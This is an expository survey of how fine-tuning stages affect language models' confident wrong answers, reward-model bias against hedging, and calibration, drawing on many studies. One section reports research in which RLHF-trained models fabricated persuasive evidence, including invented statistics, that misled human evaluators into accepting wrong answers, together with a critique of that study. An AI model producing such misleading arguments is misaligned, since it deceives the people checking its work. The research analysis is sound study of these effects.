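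The most concentrated prediction in janus's test came from text-davinci-002, which was not itself trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning was enough to turn a near tie into a 99.99% probability. The invented frog definition and the insults didn't require preference fine-tuning either, because they came from a model trained only on demonstrations.

Human preferences still influenced text-davinci-002's training, however, because a rating of 7 out of 7 is a human judgment of quality, and keeping only the top-rated answers teaches the model to imitate what labelers like. OpenAI also said that FeedME drew on the best answers from all its models, which could have included some trained by reinforcement learning. Sharpening in text-davinci-002 therefore didn't need a reward model or a reinforcement learning stage, but human preferences may have contributed to it.

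We also can't isolate what reinforcement learning did to text-davinci-003. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained their instruction-following models with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning from human rankings. If text-davinci-003 went through the same steps, it might have settled on "dist" before reinforcement learning began. OpenAI didn't release a copy from between the two stages.

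text-davinci-002 is probably not the missing "before" model for text-davinci-003, even though OpenAI called text-davinci-003 an improvement on it. text-davinci-002 gave "dist" a probability of about 1 in 250 million. Reinforcement learning mainly strengthens answers that a model already produces occasionally, so it would have had almost no chance to reward that one. More likely, OpenAI made the two models separately from code-davinci-002 or close relatives of it. If so, comparing them shows two outcomes of fine-tuning, not the effect of adding a preference stage.

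### How far one prompt can take us

janus's prompt forces an answer. After "The word is '", the natural continuation is a word, and a model has little opportunity to write "I don't understand". The test therefore shows which wrong word a model prefers and how strongly, but not whether fine-tuning makes it more likely to invent a word in the first place. To measure that, a researcher would have to leave the start of the reply open.

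The full results also cover just one token. janus reported similar findings for other tokens but didn't publish those results, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" was already famous for producing a consistent wrong answer in ChatGPT. A token chosen for that reason is more likely to show a strong, repeatable error after fine-tuning than one picked at random. The list it came from has the same bias. Rumbelow and Watkins built it from the failures of two fine-tuned models, so it would have left out any token that confused only base models.

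Nobody scored the replies for fluency without knowing which model wrote them. This matters because "deranged" could describe either a coherent but absurd sentence or an incoherent one. An insult in perfect English and the reply "I can't hear you" are both fluent. Without blind scoring, a reader could easily remember the fine-tuned models' coherent nonsense and dismiss the base models' replies as noise.

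The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that fine-tuning, even without reinforcement learning, can turn a base model's divided guess about an unreadable token into a near-certain wrong answer.

### Tests since 2023

Later researchers have studied many more glitch tokens, but to answer other questions. Land and Bartolo checked whether a model could produce a token, but didn't examine what it wrote when it failed. Their main results include a 72-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen1.5, but the only other Qwen1.5 model listed has 32 billion parameters, so the two aren't a matched pair.

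Tang and colleagues tested almost exclusively instruction-tuned or chat models. They always took the most probable token and recorded whether the model passed or failed each task. This method suits a study of repairs, but it can't distinguish a wrong answer with a probability of 33% from one with a probability of 99%.

No published study seems to compare an open base model with its own supervised and preference-tuned versions on the same under-trained tokens. This is the main gap in the evidence about these tokens.

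The nearest substitute is *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on ordinary text split into unfamiliar sequences of tokens, such as one token per letter. It tested two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, at four points: the base model, after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training. The base models received each request in a simple question-and-answer format.

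The base models' replies were barely readable. In their best result, only about 32% of the words were among the 10,000 most common in English. One base model, asked for a recipe for guests, began its reply with "I aam glade tio hear". The fine-tuned models wrote far better English, and much of the improvement came from SFT alone.

In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues asked two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to repeat oddly encoded words. The base version got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%, so the base model hadn't simply failed to understand the input. Both did about as well as chance at telling oddly encoded but correctly spelled words from real misspellings. Zheng and colleagues concluded that both models treat the input as full of spelling mistakes, but the base model copies that style while the fine-tuned one writes a clean reply.

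Chance performance could also mean that the models detected nothing odd in either word. The base models' garbled replies make the spelling explanation more plausible, though, because a model that detected nothing odd would be unlikely to write "haviin" for "having".

To find out what SFT contributes, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways. A plain question-and-answer format worked about as well as a chat template. When they joined each instruction to its response without a separator, the share of common words in the replies fell from 79% to 7%. The share was also low, at 18%, when they kept the chat template but replaced the instructions with the first halves of ordinary responses and trained the model to continue them. The model apparently needs to learn that a reply is a separate text by a different speaker and needn't match the style of the request.

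Fine-tuning could plausibly hide a misread token by changing how the model treats the prompt. A base model that treats the prompt as a damaged document may continue it with similarly damaged text, which a reader would notice. A model trained to answer in a separate turn may write clean prose even when it has misread the token. That change would come mostly from SFT.

The comparison is limited because an oddly encoded word still contains all its letters, so a fluent answer to such a prompt is usually a good one. An under-trained token may give the model nothing to recover, and the same fluency would then produce confabulation. The pattern may also not hold everywhere, because *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that how well models handle unusual encodings varies greatly with the language, the model and the task.

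The missing experiment wouldn't be especially hard to run, because researchers already know how to find under-trained tokens from a model's weights, and several developers have released checkpoints from each stage of training. A good version would test every confirmed under-trained token, record the full next-token probability distribution at each stage, and include both prompts that allow an answer like "I can't read that" and prompts that force an answer. It would also have to check whether the fine-tuning data contained the tokens. If it did, supervised fine-tuning might have taught the model to read some of them, and its answers could be more confident because they were better informed.

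## How preference data and reward models penalize expressions of doubt

Supervised fine-tuning alone turned a near tie between two wrong words into near-certainty about one of them, so a model can make confident errors without preference fine-tuning. The preference stage could still make these errors more common or remove the hedges around them. Whether it does depends on which of two answers people choose and what a reward model learns from those choices. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary questions with known answers, and much of it suggests that preference data and reward models penalize doubt.

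### How a preference becomes a probability

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choices between two options. It assumes that each answer to a prompt has a hidden reward *r*, and that a rater chooses answer *a* over answer *b* with this probability:

P(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r_a*) / (exp(*r_a*) + exp(*r_b*))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Developers train the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of these predictions. The comparisons therefore show which answer raters liked better, but not whether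 the model should have answered the prompt at all.

RLHF then trains the language model π to maximize this quantity:

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward for answers *y* to prompts *x*. In the second, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the SFT model, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the model close to text that the reward model scores accurately. It also discourages the model from producing only a single high-reward answer.

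The optimum has a simple form:

π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

π(*a*) / π(*b*) = [π_ref(*a*) / π_ref(*b*)] × exp((*r_a* − *r_b*) / β)

Preference training multiplies the odds that the SFT model already assigns to a reply. If the SFT model admits ignorance once in a thousand replies, admissions must earn about 6.9β more reward than the alternatives to reach 50%. The same advantage would raise an answer that starts at 50% to 99.9%.

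DPO gets to the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum so that it expresses the reward through the language model itself:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. That leaves a loss that depends only on the two language models and the chosen and rejected answers, *y_c* and *y_r*:

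Loss = −log σ(β log[π(*y_c* | *x*) / π_ref(*y_c* | *x*)] − β log[π(*y_r* | *x*) / π_ref(*y_r* | *x*)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. DPO does not correct for biased data, so if the rejected answers hedge more than the chosen ones, it can directly train the model to stop hedging.

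### Plain answers, strengtheners and weakeners

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a bias in a reward model, the preference data behind it and finished language models. They gave the reward model, an open one from the OpenAssistant project, questions about countries' capitals, with replies built from 30 phrases that chatbots often use. Some phrases were strengtheners ("I'm certain it's"), some weakeners ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") and some plain.

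They also counted strengtheners and weakeners in four of the datasets used to train the reward model, and asked 25 people whether they would rely on answers that began in each of these ways.

| Form of answer | Average reward | How often people relied on it | Share of rejected texts | Share of chosen texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86.3% | – | – |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89.4% | 2.95% | 2.72% |
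| Weakener | −1.86 | 9.5% | 5.02% | 4.47% |

The reward model scored plain answers highest. Answers with strengtheners scored 3.21 points lower, and answers with weakeners scored 5.89 points lower. If the model favored certainty, strengtheners should have scored highest. Since their penalty was more than half the penalty for weakeners, some of the penalty may apply to any remark about certainty, with an additional penalty for doubt.

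In the preference datasets, expressions of certainty (strengtheners) and of doubt (weakeners) were both more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones, and weakened texts 8% less often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of certainty.

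That distinction matters more because readers don't treat a plain statement as neutral. The participants saw a question and the first words of an answer from an imaginary AI called Marvin, then chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings almost as often as on strengthened ones. A model can therefore sound certain without writing "I'm certain", and readers would probably trust a flat definition of entermolecule chemistry about as much as one that claimed certainty.

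Confident errors can also hurt people's decisions after the errors stop. In a version with feedback after every question, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers among the first 20. Participants made the right decision in only 86% of the later rounds, even though Marvin's phrasing had become reliable again. When Marvin had instead hedged on five correct answers, their accuracy recovered to 98%.

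Zhou and colleagues asked language models to answer multiple-choice questions and express their certainty. Base models used more weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) than strengtheners (expressions of certainty), and so did text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained without reinforcement learning. Models trained with RLHF generally used more strengtheners, although the smallest Llama 2 chat model still used more weakeners.

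### What a gap of 5.89 points could do

Zhou and colleagues' scores differ by 5.89 between a plain answer and a hedged one. In the formula for the optimum, this gap multiplies the odds of the plain answer by exp(5.89/β), which is about 361 at β = 1 and about 1.8 at β = 10.

Suppose the SFT model hedges in half of its replies to some prompt. After training to the optimum, it would hedge in 0.3% of them at β = 1 and in 36% at β = 10. If it started at 90%, the figures would be 2.4% and 83%. The same reward model could therefore nearly eliminate hedging or only reduce it somewhat, depending on β.

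These numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't predict what happened to any real model. Reward scales are arbitrary, and doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on the same benchmark and found that the average gap between good and bad answers ranged from 0.005 to about 20 points. A gap of 5.89 therefore means little without the reward model's scale and the β the developer used. Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum.

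### How well the finding holds up

The comparison of language models is the weakest part of Zhou and colleagues' case. They use davinci as the GPT-3 "base" model, but the fine-tuned models they compare it with came from code-davinci-002 or its relatives. The Llama 2 comparison uses the right base models, but the chat versions went through both SFT and RLHF, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

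The human bias is also small. Preference data contain as many chosen texts as rejected ones, so the percentages imply that about 47% of the texts with a weakener were chosen, close to the 50% expected if there were no bias. By contrast, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's 5.89-point gap corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that a plain answer would beat a hedged one.

The mismatch may arise partly because the texts in real pairs differ in many ways at once, which dilutes the effect of a single phrase. The short test replies about capitals may also have been unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so its scores for them could be misleadingly extreme. In either case, we can't use the reward model's scores to measure how strongly people dislike expressions of doubt.

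A more basic objection is that a penalty on hedging is a fault only if it also applies when the doubt is justified. A rater who wants to know the capital of Mauritania is right to prefer "It's Nouakchott" to "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", because the question has a correct answer.

Fein and colleagues tested this by writing out correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions and putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of them. A sensible reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. The five reward models they used were OpenAssistant's, which is built on the language model DeBERTa, and four much stronger recent ones.

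| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer (MMLU questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 26.4% | 9.4 points | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 30.6 points | 2.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 22.6 points | 28.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 23.1 points | 6.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 27.1 points | 2.4% |

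The results in the last column counter the objection. A wrong answer is better with a warning than without one, yet Skywork-Llama-8B, the best of the five reward models on the general test, scored the version with the warning higher in only 2.4% of cases. On the same questions, it also scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time.

The newer models lost more accuracy than the older DeBERTa model, which had little to lose because it picked the correct solution to math problems about half the time when given two choices. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that the bias has grown, but the bias does seem to have persisted despite large improvements in reward models.

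The reward models' preference for directness isn't uniform. On one set of questions with especially plausible wrong answers, AllenAI-Llama-8B favored the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time. The models also tended to favor directness less on questions where they had ranked a wrong answer above the right one, which suggests that some of their uncertainty affects their scores.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty. They averaged each reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. Hedging then lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in every model, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Since removing most of the penalty didn't reduce average accuracy, the penalty probably wasn't helping the models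 recognize good answers.

### AI judges, and pressure in the other direction

Developers also use language models as judges, both to test other models and to produce preference data. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five judges a question, a reference answer and a model's reply, and asked whether the reply was correct. For GPT-4 replies that people had marked as correct, GPT-4o also marked 92.7% as correct, but this fell to 73.7% when the replies contained expressions of doubt. The rate for a small Llama 3 model fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%.

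Human judges with the same reference answers were about equally accurate on plain replies (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%). The test included only 100 replies of each kind, but it suggests that people can ignore a hedge when they have something to check the answer against. The bias in preference data may come partly from raters who couldn't check answers and used tone as a clue, although this is a guess.

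Weakeners can greatly change the result of a contest between models. With a larger Llama 3 model as judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's answers. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to such wording, so current judges may do better.

Whether a reward model penalizes hedging depends on its training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that when a reward model was trained on pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and more hedged, the correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

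Some developers penalize hedging on purpose, because a model can hedge to avoid being marked wrong, for example by captioning an animal as "possibly a dog or maybe a wolf". *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond a quota that grows with the caption's length. Five extra hedges cut it by about 39%. The rule counts words such as "perhaps" and "seems", so beyond the quota it penalizes justified doubt as much as evasion.

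### Reward for high stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had models rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, instead of studying phrases. Their comparison was better controlled than that of Zhou and colleagues because they tested models immediately before and after the preference stage. That stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, for one pair of models and DPO for the other. The SFT models spread their ratings fairly widely, while the preference-trained models put nearly all of theirs near the top.

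Leng and colleagues had reward models compare two copies of the same existing answer, one with a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 and the other with a random rating from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher rating, even when raters had rejected the answer. Existing preference datasets seldom contain confidence ratings, so the reward models had apparently learned this preference from other kinds of examples and generalized it to the ratings.

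Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. In the first, PPO-M, they trained the reward model further on chosen and rejected answers with random confidence ratings added, so that it would score a chosen answer higher when the stated confidence was high and a rejected answer higher when the stated confidence was low.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. The software removes the confidence rating from an answer, obtains a reward *r̂* for what remains, and compares this with a running average of recent rewards, Δ*r*. With the stated confidence *s* rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is:

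*r* = *r̂* + 2(*r̂* − Δ*r*)(*s* − 0.5)

At a stated confidence of 90%, the correction adds 0.8 points to an answer that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points from an answer that scores one point below. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer scores above average. The correction is only as good as the reward model, because a fluent invention that scores above average would also gain points for confidence.

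Both corrections reduced the error they targeted, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When Llama 3 8B answered commonsense questions directly, this error was 0.21 after SFT, 0.17 after ordinary PPO, 0.12 with PPO-M and 0.05 with PPO-C. Accuracy was about 77% with both corrections and 76% with ordinary PPO. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, barely changed.

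In those figures, ordinary PPO had a lower calibration error than SFT, although Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse. Their results for Llama 3 8B show a lower error after PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons. Accuracy often rose too, which can close the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model stays just as confident. When Mistral 7B answered directly, the error rose on five of six datasets, mostly by small amounts.

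As a control, Leng and colleagues repeated PPO-M with the same prompts but the uncorrected reward model. The error on the commonsense questions was 0.22, compared with 0.12 with the corrected reward model. The corrected model gave a lower error on all six datasets when Llama 3 8B answered directly. The two runs differed only in the reward model, so its bias reaches the language model, at least when training prompts ask for confidence ratings.

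### Training on questions that nobody could check

Confidence can also come from better arguments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. People with limited time then judged whether the models' outputs were correct, without knowing which came from before RLHF and which from after.

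| Task | Change in human approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the outputs were hardly any more correct. Wen and colleagues also read the model's arguments about the stories and found that it fabricated evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. Afterward it was more persuasive, and in one case the model backed a wrong answer with invented economic statistics that convinced the evaluator.

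In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. They also found that the reward models received none of the story text. The language model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and its reward didn't depend on the facts of the story, so it could only learn to argue more plausibly.

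When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested these changes only with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since human raters often don't see everything. Chandna and colleagues replied that judges in the earlier work that inspired the setup had other help checking arguments.

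The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it makes the experiment more relevant to degenerate input. A question about a story that the software cut off resembles a question about an image that was never attached. In this setting, preference training seems to have taken a model that already invented evidence and made its inventions more convincing.

Even so, the evidence is limited. Because the model had to choose an answer, the task couldn't show whether RLHF would have discouraged an honest "the story doesn't say". The observations about fabricated evidence came from reading examples, with no count of how often each kind occurred. The result may also depend on the model. When Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose.

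### Whether preference data include meaningless prompts

None of these experiments scored answers about an invented term or an under-trained token. If a reward model has rarely seen such prompts, it scores them by extrapolating from ordinary questions, just as it did with confidence ratings. Ordinary questions usually have a direct answer, and giving it is usually better, so the reward model may wrongly favor direct answers when a question has no answer.

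Some preference data must contain degenerate prompts. Chatbot Arena, which supplied the comparisons for Wen and colleagues' general reward model, collects whatever its users type, which surely includes garbled questions and references to missing files. What a reward model would learn from these prompts depends on whether raters can recognize a wrong answer. Anyone can tell that red has no weight, or that "distribute" is not a repetition of " SolidGoldMagikarp", so an honest rater should mark down a confident wrong answer. A rater who doesn't know biochemistry can't easily tell that entermolecule chemistry is made up and might well choose the more fluent definition.

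Whether a good reply is penalized also depends on its wording. Zhou and colleagues count "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" as weakeners. But "There is no such field as entermolecule chemistry" and "You haven't attached an image" express no doubt, so a reward model that penalizes hedging could still score them highly. The bias therefore most directly discourages tentative answers and admissions of ignorance, and it may not stop a model from rejecting a bad question outright if the model can recognize one.

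A simple test could score a reward model's preferences among three replies to a question about an invented term: an unhedged definition, the same definition with a hedge, and an unhedged denial that the term exists. If the unhedged definition scored above the hedged one but not above the denial, preference training would mainly remove warnings from fabricated definitions. If it scored above both, training would also make fabricated definitions more frequent.

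## What fine-tuning does to calibration

If reward models favor high stated confidence, training a language model against them could make it overconfident, which researchers usually measure by testing calibration. Most studies find that base models are well calibrated on ordinary questions and that fine-tuned models are less so. Researchers disagree about which part of fine-tuning worsens calibration, and their main tests used questions that have answers.

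### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers sort *N* answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, then average the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving larger bins more weight:

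ECE = Σ (|*B_m*| / *N*) × |accuracy(*B_m*) − confidence(*B_m*)|

Here *B_m* is one bin and |*B_m*| is the number of answers in it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 points |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points |

Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12. ECE counts the overconfidence in the first row and the underconfidence in the last row as the same kind of error.

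A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. This model got 61 of 100 answers right, so it could have reached an ECE of zero by claiming 61% confidence every time. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 50% is no better than guessing. But AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so a model could inflate all its confidence levels and keep the same score.

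The results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. They can use the probability of an answer's tokens, check how often sampled answers agree, or ask the model how confident it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly by another, and that users see only the text.

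### Early evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

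Models trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated on the same kind of test, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected their calibration. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. This suggests that RLHF mostly exaggerated the models' confidence and that their probabilities still contained information about which answers were doubtful.

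Later OpenAI models fit this pattern too. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4o mini's raw confidence was exactly 100% on 45.7% of the questions and GPT-4o's was exactly 100% on 22.7%. After recalibration, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 0.048 on every benchmark tested.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, using part of MMLU. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, so it can't show how much of the harm came from RLHF.

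GPT-4's calibration got worse with fine-tuning, but the model did not become less truthful overall. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the version trained with RLHF did much better. A model can give fewer false answers after fine-tuning even if its confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are false.

Other developers haven't followed OpenAI in publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no such results. Most of the later evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with open models.

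### Why predicting text should produce calibration

Confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice tests, where the whole answer is one letter, than in open-ended replies, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but have different token probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group had the correct answer. They call a model "semantically calibrated" if this confidence matches its accuracy across many questions.

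Nothing in pretraining explicitly asks for this, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it should happen anyway. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Take all the questions on which a model gives its favorite answer probability *q*, and suppose that answer is right a fraction *p* of the time. The part of the loss that depends on *q* is:

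Loss = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

This loss is lowest when *q* = *p*. If the model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, its loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% cuts the loss to 0.673. The model can make this improvement without learning any new facts, just by becoming less confident on a recognizable set of questions. A long training run should already have made such a simple change.

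However, a model writes one token at a time, so to lower the probability of every reply that means "Paris", it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before it has written anything. It can do this only if it can already predict how often its replies would have each meaning. That seems plausible for a question about a capital city, but not for a hard math problem that the model has to work through first.

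Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The claim that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments is a reasonable but unproven assumption, and they have partial results on which adjustments are easy.

### Why rewards give no such guarantee

The argument depends on the loss. Suppose that on some set of questions, a model can narrow the answer to two candidates, and the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. Cross-entropy training would teach it to give them 60% and 40% probability. Now reward the model with one point for each right answer, as RLVR does. If it gives the first answer with probability *q*, its average reward is:

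0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

This is highest when *q* = 1, so the model should always give the first answer. Its samples will then all agree, although they are right only 60% of the time. A penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With β = 0.1, the optimal odds of the first answer are about 7.4 times the starting odds, which raises its probability from 60% to 92%.

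Someone who asks once gets a right answer 52% of the time from the calibrated model (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and 60% of the time from the fully rewarded one. But the fully rewarded model gives the same answer every time, so asking again no longer shows how uncertain that answer is.

The same applies to RLHF and to DPO, which has the same optimum. DPO's loss uses the logarithm of the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another, so minimizing it doesn't require the answers' own probabilities to match how often they are right. Reward training doesn't necessarily ruin calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues say only that their theory gives no reason to expect models to stay calibrated after it.

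### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on base and fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for math, with step-by-step reasoning.

Nearly all the base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. That fits the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers but doesn't require those answers to be correct. Many of the fine-tuned models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

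The most useful comparison for separating the training stages tested the base Mistral 7B against a version with SFT and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. This is direct evidence that a preference stage can harm calibration beyond any effect of SFT, though it comes from one model family. The larger set of fine-tuned models doesn't separate RLHF from RLVR.

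Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration even without fine-tuning. On math problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. If a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts and the rest are spread across different wrong answers, its most common answer is right but its confidence is only 60%. If that happens on nearly every question, accuracy is far above confidence. Fine-tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on grade-school problems, but overconfident on the harder set.

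Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism. They gave base models of five sizes a small trainable add-on and trained each model to predict the spread of its own final answers from the question alone. Models that learned to do this better were also better calibrated. Most of the poor predictions came from models that reasoned step by step.

### The chat template and the tuned weights

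Fine-tuned models normally run inside a chat template, which could itself cause some of the miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the template's effect from that of fine-tuning by testing six pairs of open models on MMLU. They ran each base model without a template and each fine-tuned model with and without one. They measured confidence using the probabilities of the four answer letters.

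| Model | ECE, base | ECE, fine-tuned without template | ECE, fine-tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, the change in weights added 0.131 to the error and the template added another 0.027, so the weights account for about five-sixths of the increase. The split varies a lot between models. In Llama 3.1 8B the template added almost as much error as the weights, while in Qwen3 4B it added hardly any. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points with the new weights and 1.1 more with the template.

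These results rule out the template as the main cause, but they don't show whether SFT or preference training was responsible, because "fine-tuned" here covers everything the developers did after pretraining.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer if it appears to be their own. They put each of the four options in turn in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the option was in the assistant's message, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points higher.

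Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers were presented as the model's own, the total was between 198% and 315%. Since the researchers had inserted every option, the models often expressed confidence in answers they would not have given. A chatbot asked whether it is sure about something it has just invented may therefore overstate its confidence simply because the invention is in its own turn.

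### How much harm comes from SFT alone

SFT can harm calibration even though it uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned several open base models on instruction datasets, with no preference stage, and found that calibration on MMLU got worse.

They attribute this to a mismatch between the instructions a model learns from and the questions researchers test it on. Earlier theoretical work put an upper limit on calibration error under this kind of mismatch. The limit is higher when a model's internal features are less varied, and fine-tuning tends to make them less varied. A higher limit allows a larger error but doesn't prove that one will occur.

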